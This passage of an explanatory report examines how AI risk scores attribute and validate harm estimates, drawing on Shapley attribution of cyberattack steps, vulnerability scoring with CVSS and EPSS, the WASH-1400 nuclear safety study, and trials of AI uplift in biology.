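| Movement, access, privileges | 2.45 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Movement, privileges, access | 2.94 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Privileges, access, movement | 2.16 | 1.21 | 0.20 |
| Privileges, movement, access | 2.94 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.35** | **0.76** | **0.46** |

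The averages add up to Model A's full $3.57 million increase over the baseline. Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only method that satisfies a short list of rules, including that the contributions add up to the total and that inputs with the same effect get the same credit.

*Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether rules for dividing winnings suit this purpose. It's unclear why contributions should add up when inputs interact, and a Shapley value has no obvious meaning of its own. For example, the $2.35 million for access is an average over imaginary sequences of changes. It differs from both the harm that would disappear if Model A lost its skill at gaining access ($2.94 million) and the harm that this skill would add by itself ($1.80 million).

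SaferAI avoids the averaging by working with logarithms. Model A multiplies the chance of gaining access by 2.8, of moving through the network by 1.36 and of raising privileges by 1.2, which together multiply the harm by 4.57. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each input's contribution is the same whatever order the inputs are taken in. Access gets a share of log 2.8 / log 4.57, or 68%, while movement gets 20% and privileges 12%.

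In dollars, the shares are 66%, 21% and 13%. They differ from the logarithmic shares because the two methods treat gains that need more than one change differently. Changing one input at a time accounts for $2.36 million of the rise, and the other $1.21 million arises only when inputs change together. The Shapley calculation in dollars splits each joint gain equally among the inputs involved. Movement is therefore credited with half of the $0.65 million that comes from combining better access with better movement, though access improved far more. Logarithms give credit according to the proportional change in each input, which suits a formula that multiplies its inputs.

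The two methods nearly agree here, but equal splitting can make the result useless. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that in some products every input gets the same share, whatever its value. Suppose a novice has no chance of completing any of the three steps without AI, and reaches the usual 56%, 68% and 24% with Model A. The harm is zero until all three chances have risen, so each test gets a third of the credit. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because no multiplier turns zero into 56%. For this attacker, it would be better to report that all three abilities were necessary.

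Contributions also need error bars. The logarithmic share for privileges ranges from about 3% to 31% across the Wilson interval for Model A's result on raising privileges.

### Compared with what?

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that analysts can set up the calculation in several ways and get different answers, so Shapley's proof doesn't give every score a single correct explanation. One choice is the baseline that the model is compared with. Compared with no AI, Model A's result on raising privileges adds $0.46 million of harm. Compared with Model B, Model A causes $1.43 million less harm, and the same result contributes −$3.26 million to that difference, with +$1.32 million from access and +$0.50 million from movement.

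*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a similar result for another attribution method, where two common baselines can give opposite signs for most inputs. It argues that different baselines answer different questions, so the disagreement isn't a failure, but researchers must state which baseline they used. A regulator who wants to know how much harm AI adds needs to compare a model with no AI, while a customer choosing between two models needs to compare them with each other.

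Using the average model as the baseline would be a mistake for most safety decisions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that in a simple weighted sum, an input equal to its average gets no credit. In the invented attack, if every model on the market scored 0.9 on gaining access, Model A's skill at it would also get no credit, even though it would help criminals as much as before.

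### What-if tests

Shapley values divide up harm that is already in the score. To find out what would raise the score next, an analyst can change one test result and rerun the calculation. For Model A, in millions of dollars:

| Test | Shapley value | Added by a gain of 0.1 | Added by a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | 2.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Moving through | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
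| Raising privileges | 0.46 | 0.76 | 6.85 |

The ability to raise privileges has contributed least to Model A's harm so far, but improving it would add by far the most. Model A is already close to the top of the scale on the other two tests, and its users usually fail at raising privileges. A developer who used only the Shapley values to choose which ability to watch in the next version would therefore pick the wrong one.

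The same method can estimate how much a safeguard would reduce expected harm. If a safeguard stopped all of Model A's help with gaining access, expected harm would fall by $2.94 million. Stopping its help with movement would reduce it by $1.21 million, and stopping its help with privileges by $0.76 million. These reductions can't be added together, because each includes some attacks that the others would also prevent. Their sum, $4.91 million, is more than the whole rise in expected harm due to Model A.

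A what-if test that changes only one result may describe a model that nobody could build. Scores on different capability tests tend to rise together, so a developer who improves a model's skill at privilege escalation will probably improve its other skills too. Changing several results at once, by amounts that match past progress, would give a more realistic forecast.

### What SaferAI found

Murray and colleagues applied the logarithmic method to the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage in each of their nine cybercrime scenarios. With AI at the level of late 2025, the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. Language models supplied most of the estimates, and their stated reasons were that more frequent attacks would attract the police and that attackers lack the infrastructure for them. With AI that could solve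 every task in both benchmarks, fewer of the factors' shares were extreme.

Some contributions were negative, meaning that a factor fell when attackers used AI. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell at the late-2025 level, partly as an artifact of the narrow ranges that also lowered some of the harm estimates. Errors like this carry over into the attribution, where they can be mistaken for findings about crime, but an unexpected negative share is also a useful sign that the estimates need checking.

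The published shares don't show how much the harm changed. Murray and colleagues divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values, so the sizes of the shares add up to 100% in every scenario. A scenario in which harm rises by a tenth can therefore look the same as one in which it rises tenfold. To calculate the shares, they also multiply together the average of each factor, while their estimates of total harm keep each specialist's answers together. As a result, the shares may break down a different amount of harm from the published estimate.

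Murray and colleagues also divided the change in the chance of success among the steps of the attack. The most influential steps were gaining access, running malicious code, raising privileges, moving through the network and the final damaging step, but there was no consistent pattern. At the late-2025 level, gaining access was among the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative share in others. In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, raising privileges accounted for much of the increase at that level, while moving through the network accounted for little. The steps contributed more evenly when the AI had mastered both benchmarks.

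To find the steps where attackers still fail most often, SaferAI uses a measure called normalized surprisal. If p is the chance of completing a step, given success at the earlier ones, the step's share is:

share = −log p / (sum of −log p over all steps)

The less likely a step is to succeed, the larger its share, and a step that is certain to succeed gets zero. In the invented attack without AI, gaining access and raising privileges each have 41%, and movement has 18%. With Model A, access falls to 24% and movement to 16%, while raising privileges goes up to 60%. Its share grows because the other steps have become easier faster, so this step now stops a larger part of the attacks, even though attackers are no worse at it than before.

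In the ransomware scenario, SaferAI found that raising privileges was a bigger bottleneck than moving through the network when attackers had no AI, but a smaller one when they had late-2025 AI. Gaining access was the second-biggest bottleneck in both cases, but became less important once AI had mastered the benchmarks. The reversal between privileges and movement is weak evidence, because SaferAI's baseline chances of success are 70% for raising privileges and 65% for movement, which would make movement the bigger bottleneck from the start. The result probably depends on the curves fitted around those numbers.

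When the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, a defence that halves the success rate at any step halves the harm, whether the step is easy or hard for attackers. Where defenders should spend therefore depends on how much each halving would cost, which surprisal doesn't measure. So surprisal alone doesn't support SaferAI's suggestion that defenders might spend more on the steps that are bottlenecks.

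### What readers learn from an explanation

In a survey by Emmerson and colleagues, 21 users of the Systemic Risk Index explored its website freely and then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent, and that statement had the lowest average rating. Twenty found it clear whether a higher score was better. Twelve said they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result, and 12 said the site made it clear that one score isn't enough to call an organisation safe.

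At least ten people therefore claimed to know what the score meant but not what it left out, and at most one claimed the opposite. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small group. Showing people a false conclusion, such as "a model with a score of 80 is twice as safe as one with 40", and counting how many reject it would be a stronger test than asking them to judge their own understanding.

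Studies of other kinds of AI advice suggest that explanations do little to help people notice errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, some of whom could see how a model worked while others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should have. Seeing how a model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

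In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% did so with one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI system's predictions made people more confident but no more accurate. Neither study used risk scores for AI models, and a regulator who has weeks to study a score may do better than volunteers who had only minutes. Still, these results give a publisher little reason to expect that showing how a score was calculated will be enough for readers to catch a mistake in it.

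The arithmetic of an explanation can't reveal such a mistake either, because the method makes the shares add up to exactly 100% whatever numbers an analyst puts in. Raising privileges accounts for 12% of Model A's logarithmic rise under the straight-line rule and 3% under the curve that the invented specialists drew, and both sets of shares add up correctly. If Model A had memorised leaked answers to the test of gaining access, the calculation would still assign that test $2.35 million.

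An explanation helps critics decide what to check. Someone who learns that two-thirds of the rise comes from gaining access can look for leaked questions in that test, or ask whether real criminals need help with that step. Showing that the score is right takes evidence from outside the calculation. Doctors could follow the points in 2HELPS2B from the start, but they needed data from new patients to find out whether its percentages were accurate elsewhere. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested it on shorter brain recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. Of the 218 recordings with a score of one, 26 (12%) were followed by seizures within a day, the same percentage the original table gives.

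## Testing risk scores where outcomes are on record

Doctors in Taiwan could test 2HELPS2B because it gives seizure risk as a percentage and the hospital had recorded which patients later had seizures. Few recorded harms can be traced to AI, so it is easier to learn how to do this kind of check from older fields. Attackers exploit thousands of software flaws every month, which gives analysts plenty of outcomes to compare with a score. Nuclear reactors almost never melt down, so analysts can test forecasts of reactor accidents against only a handful of events.

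### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that end in harm above cases that don't. Suppose a score flags 585 of 10,000 software flaws as dangerous, and attackers go on to exploit 100 of the 10,000:

| | Exploited | Not exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 |

The score flagged 90 of the 100 exploited flaws, so its *recall* is 90%. Only 90 of the 585 flagged flaws were exploited, so its *precision* is 15%. It also flagged 495 of the 9,900 unexploited flaws, so its *false positive rate* is 5%.

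A different cut-off would change all three figures. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited flaw scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, counting ties as half. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 84% for the four-input credit score was the area under its ROC curve.

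The ROC curve can be misleading when harm is rare. In the table, about five in six flags are false alarms despite a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, because harmless flaws far outnumber exploited ones. Analysts often plot precision against recall instead. On that curve, a random ranking gets an area about equal to the share of cases that end in harm, which is 0.01 here, so an area of 0.3 could be good or poor depending on how common the harm is.

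Both areas depend only on how the forecasts are ranked, so dividing every forecast by ten would leave them unchanged but make the forecasts badly wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, an analyst groups forecasts of similar size and plots each group's average forecast against the share of its cases in which the event happened. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration. Each group has to be large. If 50 flaws each had a 10% chance of exploitation, anything from one to nine exploited flaws would be unsurprising even if the forecasts were right.

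The Brier score summarises the errors in one number. For n forecasts p, with the outcome o equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / n

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 flaws a 5% chance of exploitation, and attackers exploit 20 of them. The Brier score is (20 × 0.95² + 980 × 0.05²)/1,000 = 0.0205. A correct forecast of 2% for every flaw would have scored almost the same, 0.0196. Yet the 5% forecast is 2.5 times too high, and any estimate of expected harm based on it would be 2.5 times too high as well. A forecast of 0% for every flaw would have scored 0.0200, which is better than the 5% forecast.

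When an event is rare, even a poor forecast can therefore get a low Brier score, so the score has to be compared with a baseline. Giving every case the average rate would score 0.0196 here. Comparing totals would have exposed the error faster. The forecast implied 50 exploited flaws, and if it were right and the flaws were independent, the chance of seeing 20 or fewer would be far below 1 in 10,000.

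All these checks need data that played no part in building the score. A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training data and do much worse on new data. For a forecast, the best test is usually to train on one period and predict a later one, since that is how people will use it.

### CVSS, a formula for severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst describes the flaw by choosing from a few options for each of eight properties, and a fixed formula converts the choices into a score. In version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within the part of the system that contains it, the formula is:

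exploitability = 8.22 × access route × complexity × privileges needed × user action needed

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a total loss, 0.22 for a partial loss and 0 for none. A flaw that anyone can attack over a network (0.85), with little difficulty (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without tricking a user (0.85) has an exploitability of 3.89. If the attack causes a total loss of all three, the impact is 5.87 and the score is 9.8. If the attacker needs an ordinary user's account, the value for privileges drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8.

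The formula adds exploitability to impact, so a high impact can raise the score even when an attack is nearly impossible. If every exploitability property is set to its hardest option, the attacker needs physical access, special preparation, an administrator's account and a user's cooperation. Exploitability is then only 0.12, but a total loss still brings the score to 6.0, which counts as "medium". The risk equation multiplies instead, so a tiny chance of success makes the whole product tiny.

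The constants came from expert opinion. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains that the system's maintainers first sorted a set of real flaws by severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the sorting. To check the result, Mell and colleagues had 12 of the maintainers compare 66 common combinations of properties. The official scores differed from the closest scoring system consistent with their combined judgement by only 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation therefore represents the maintainers' opinions well, but this check doesn't show whether attackers prefer flaws with high scores.

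The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", but people use it as one. US federal guidance told organisations to use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first, according to Allodi and Massacci (2013) in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*. They tested how well a CVSS score of 6 or more identified exploited flaws, using the security company Symantec's records of real attacks. Attackers had exploited about 1,300 of the almost 50,000 flaws in the comparison. Of the exploited flaws, 78.7% scored 6 or more, but only 44.4% of the others scored below 6. As a result, fewer than 4% of the flaws that scored 6 or more had been exploited.

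Knowing what criminals were selling was far more informative than CVSS scores. About 76% of the flaws in attack kits on the black market also appeared in Symantec's records. Allodi and Massacci estimated that patching by CVSS score alone would reduce risk by about 3%, while also considering published attack code or the black market could reduce it by up to 60%. CVSS describes the flaw, but exploitation also depends on what attackers want and which tools they have.

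The inputs to the formula are also less objective than they look. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 196 professional users whose ratings differed from one another's and sometimes from their own earlier ratings. Version 4 of CVSS replaces the formula with a lookup table (CERT/CC, *CVSS v4*), but people still have to rate each flaw first.

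### EPSS, a forecast trained on attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the international organisation of security teams that also maintains CVSS, updates the probability for every flaw daily. Users can combine these probabilities in ways that an index doesn't allow. If a server has 20 flaws with a 2% chance each, and the chances are independent, there is a 33% chance that attackers will try to exploit at least one of them in those 30 days.

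The first version had 16 inputs, was simple enough for a spreadsheet, and predicted whether a flaw would be exploited in its first year. Even so, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reported that selecting 1,091 flaws with it caught as many exploited ones as selecting the 2,773 that CVSS scored at 7 or above. Later versions use gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

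*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how version 3 was built. Sensors around the world had recorded 6.4 million attempts to exploit a flaw, counting each flaw at most once a day. The model learned which of 1,477 inputs tended to precede such attempts. The inputs include the flaw's age, the software's maker, published attack code and the individual CVSS ratings. Experts suggested many of the inputs, but the data determined how much each one counts.

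They trained the model on data up to the end of October 2022, left a gap of one month, and predicted exploitation in December. At the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, the results were:

| | Area under precision-recall curve | Share of flaws flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 | 0.051 | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS version 1 | 0.300 | 2.9% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
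| EPSS version 2 | 0.429 | 4.0% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3 | 0.780 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all flaws that month, so a random ranking would have had an area of about 0.04, hardly worse than CVSS. Flagging every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 still caught 82% of the exploited ones, compared with 58% for a random selection of the same size. EPSS version 3 caught the same share by flagging only 7.3% of flaws.

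The table also shows how much the choice of curve matters. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) says the original study of version 1 reported a seemingly strong area of 0.838 under the ROC curve. Under the precision-recall curve, with later data and a shorter forecast period, version 1 has an area of 0.300.

Version 3 was also well calibrated, with a calibration plot close to the diagonal. Jacobs and colleagues cite its Brier score of 0.0162 as further evidence, but the score is more useful when compared with a constant forecast. Forecasting either 4% or zero for every flaw would have scored about 0.04, so EPSS cut the error by roughly 60%.

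The current version, the fifth, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which develops the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, against 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Version 3 scored higher, at 0.780, but the newer versions have different outcomes to predict, so the drop doesn't mean that EPSS has got worse. The company's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that the record of exploitation now includes malware and attacks detected on individual computers. It also says that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years, which is a reason to keep testing a score after it has passed once.

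### Harder tests

The December 2022 test used a new month, but nearly all the flaws had already been in the training data at earlier dates. Attackers tend to keep using what works, so part of the task was to recognise flaws already under attack. That is useful to someone deciding what to patch, but it is easier than predicting which new flaws attackers will take up. Empirical Security's *Performance* reports a precision of 99.3% for the company's commercial model in early 2026, and attacks that were already under way probably explain much of that high figure.

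Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, set a harder task. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and removed any flaw that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already put in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CVSS and EPSS version 4 then each picked 5% of the rest, and Martinuz and Ceravolo counted how many of the picks entered the catalogue in the next 180 days:

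| Flaws published | Later entered the catalogue | EPSS caught | CVSS caught | A random 5% would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

In the first period, EPSS caught 14 flaws that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught three that EPSS missed. If the flaws were independent and the scores equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. In the second period the counts were one and two, which is no evidence that either score is better. In each period, more than half of the flaws were missed by both scores.

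CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. The combination of properties that gives 9.8 in the worked example is one of the most common. In 2025, the CVSS list had 1,919 places, and 1,678 of them had to be filled from 3,743 flaws that all scored 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by publication date. Other choices among the tied flaws could have given CVSS from three to nine catches, still well short of 16. In the second period they could have given it one to five, so the tie-break decided which score came out ahead. Anyone who uses a coarse score to fill a fixed number of places needs a rule for ties and should test that rule along with the score.

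The two scores for one flaw from December 2025 moved in opposite directions. A week after publication, its CVSS score was 9.9 and its EPSS probability was 3.5%. By day 30, EPSS had risen to 63.8%, while the CVSS score had fallen to 8.8 because the NVD had supplied its own ratings, which took precedence over another provider's. CVSS no longer selected the flaw, but CISA added it to the catalogue in March 2026.

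Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) judged EPSS much more harshly in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. Of 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS probability of 50% or more before they were listed, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The missing scores are a limitation for users, though some may be missing only because the study sampled scores once a month.

The 50% threshold is a poor test of a forecast of rare events. Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and ten others each have a 60% chance. Attackers would exploit about ten of the first group and six of the second, so even perfect forecasts would have given most of the exploited flaws a 1% chance. Looking only at exploited flaws also hides false alarms. Twelve of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws in the study had a CVSS score of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600 flaws in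 the sample.

### What EPSS has that AI risk scores lack

EPSS's main advantage is that it has many outcomes to test against. Sensors detect attempts to exploit about 12,000 different flaws a month, and every forecast can be checked after 30 days, so a developer can find out within weeks whether a new version of the score is better. The Systemic Risk Index covers only 18 AI models, and nobody has a record of the harm each one caused. With only Models A and B to compare, a coin toss would have a 50% chance of picking the riskier one.

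EPSS also predicts a clearly defined event, an attempt to exploit a flaw. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw, so patching in response to a high score doesn't remove the evidence that the score was right. FIRST archives the daily scores, which let Martinuz and Ceravolo check old forecasts without relying on the developer.

Even so, EPSS covers only part of the risk equation, because it predicts attempts but not how many succeed or how much damage they do. Its sensors mostly detect widespread attacks on internet-connected systems. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. They found that EPSS gives very low probabilities to flaws in substation equipment, since ordinary criminals can't easily make money from them. But a government planning sabotage has other motives, so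 a score trained on frequent attacks can be accurate overall and still miss the rare ones that matter most.

### WASH-1400

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of a disaster without a long record of disasters. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, also called the Reactor Safety Study, which was led by the physicist Norman Rasmussen. His team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch on whether each safety system works. To estimate how often a safety system would fail, they used fault trees, which break its failure down into failures of pumps, valves and operators. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks follow the same approach.

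For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, a burst pipe leads to a core melt once in 100,000 years. WASH-1400 added up the frequencies of many such sequences. Its central estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and its upper bound was one per 3,000.

People involved in the Reactor Safety Study had doubts before it began. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one adviser, Stephen Hanauer, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics later attacked the study's incomplete data, faulty calculations, limited peer review and misleading comparisons with other risks. The government was using the study as proof that reactors were safe, a claim that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977)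 disputed.

Dependence between failures was one of the hardest problems, and dependence between the steps of a cyberattack is a hard problem too. Two backup pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut, they will both fail about one time in 1,000.

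The commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1979), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe their task as clarifying the study's achievements and limitations and assessing the criticism. Lewis praised the method on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said the group had no reason to think the risk estimate was too high or too low. But they were sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in that estimate. The electricity industry's research institute was more confident, and argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that any understatement of the risk was by a factor of less than four, and that the study had more likely overstated it.

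On 18 January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress its response to the review, with a covering letter (Hendrie 1979). The American Nuclear Society calls the response a partial rejection of the study. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on, and the accident did much to restore the study's reputation.

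The accident supported the study's account of how a core might melt more than its estimate of how often. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At the study's central estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 2.5%, and at its upper bound the chance was about 15%. The accident was therefore quite strong evidence against the central estimate and much weaker evidence against the upper bound, which fits Lewis's view that the range should have been wider. With only one event, the melt rate is still very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about one in 20,000 reactor-years to one in 90. The reactor at Three Mile Island also differed in design from the two the study had analysed.

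### Predicted and observed core melts

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's central estimate predicts about one core melt. Major accidents have destroyed or badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the estimate were right and melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of cores gives three, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%.

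So the estimate looks either clearly wrong or just somewhat low, depending on whether analysts count melted cores or accidents. They also have to decide whether to include the smaller melts at several early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966. It is best to settle these rules before looking at the results, because with so few events each decision changes the answer.

The comparison is also unfair in one way, because WASH-1400 covered two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design and no comparable containment building. The United States has had one major core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about one in 200,000 to one in 900, which includes the study's central estimate of one in 20,000 but also rates ten times higher and almost ten times lower. After half a century, we still can't tell from the American record whether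 the central estimate was right.

### When nothing has happened

A record with no events at all still sets an upper limit on the risk. If an event happens at an average rate of r per year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at the 95% level:

r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 30 years without an event, the upper limit on the rate is 0.1 events per year, or one event in ten years. After four years it is 0.75 per year, so a short record without events provides almost no evidence about a disaster that might happen once a century. Lowering the limit to one event in 100 years takes 300 years without an event.

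American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, which gives an upper limit of one in 1,500 per reactor-year on the chance of a melt. US regulators use a benchmark of less than one in 10,000. Demonstrating that would take 30,000 reactor-years without a melt, or about three centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. Even the one in 1,500 limit is too low, because starting the count just after an accident leaves out the accident. The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for reactors over 50 years and far more doubtful for a technology that changes every few months.

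Safety engineers therefore test the parts of the model for which they have data. If a fault tree uses a failure rate of 1 in 100 for an emergency pump, and the plants' records show 40 failures in 1,000 starts, the estimate is too low by a factor of four. Engineers can find this error without waiting for a core to melt.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also studies near misses and estimates how likely each one was to end in core damage. If ten incidents in a year each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the chance that at least one would do so was about 1%. This estimate still needs a model for the further failures that would have damaged the core, but it takes the events that did occur from the record.

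## Testing AI risk scores against real harm

Reactor engineers can check a pump's failure rate against plant records even if no core has melted. Builders of AI risk scores have done much less of this. SaferAI acknowledges that it hasn't yet compared its nine cybercrime models with data on real incidents. Murray and colleagues call the method "validated", by which they mean that they have applied it extensively to cyberattacks. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare any AI risk score with the harm that followed. The existing evidence covers separate parts of the path from a test result to harm.

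### Forecasts of behaviour after release

The closest thing to such a study examines how a model behaves, not how much harm it causes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in everyday use. The researchers took the openings of conversations with the older GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and compared the rate of bad replies with the rate in actual use. They also reran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations, which let them separate the error from using an older model's conversations from the error caused by the artificial environment.

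The simulation's forecasts beat those from a set of deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content. If the two methods were equally good and the categories independent, the simulation would do better in at least six about 25% of the time, so this is weak evidence that it is better. But the study shows that a developer can record a forecast before release and check it against real use afterwards.

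The number of harmful answers a model gives depends on both its rate of bad replies and how often people make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the two to estimate that number. Refusal rates were broadly similar across categories of content, but the estimated number of harmful answers varied greatly. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests in two categories. If people make a million requests a year in one and a thousand in the other, the model gives 20,000 harmful answers in the first and 20 in the second.

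### Trials of biological work

An uplift trial gives some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compares how well they do the same task. It tests one factor in the risk equation, the chance of success. Early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025 with eight and ten people, neither of which found a clear effect. It also lists a trial in which uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, the order that capability tests would predict.

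*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks. Ten of them answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47, who could program, worked either with AI or without it throughout, and most did a single coding task. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Accuracy rose a little over threefold.

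AI systems often did better alone than these novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The models' own test scores therefore overstated how well these novices could do using AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. In this trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and had to work out the methods themselves. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

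If AI had raised the odds of success as much as it did in the computer study, about 17 of the 77 would have finished. The trial's 95% interval rules out an effect that large, but it runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group reached the step.

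One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that text can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that bad advice was also to blame. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments. According to their notebooks, 27 people used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the manual part, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

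The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Even so, a test of whether models choose the right fragments when a novice asks a vague question might have predicted the trial's result better than a test written by experts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

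### What forecasters expected

Forecasters had recorded their predictions before the laboratory results came in. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks were:

| | Internet only | With AI |
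|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

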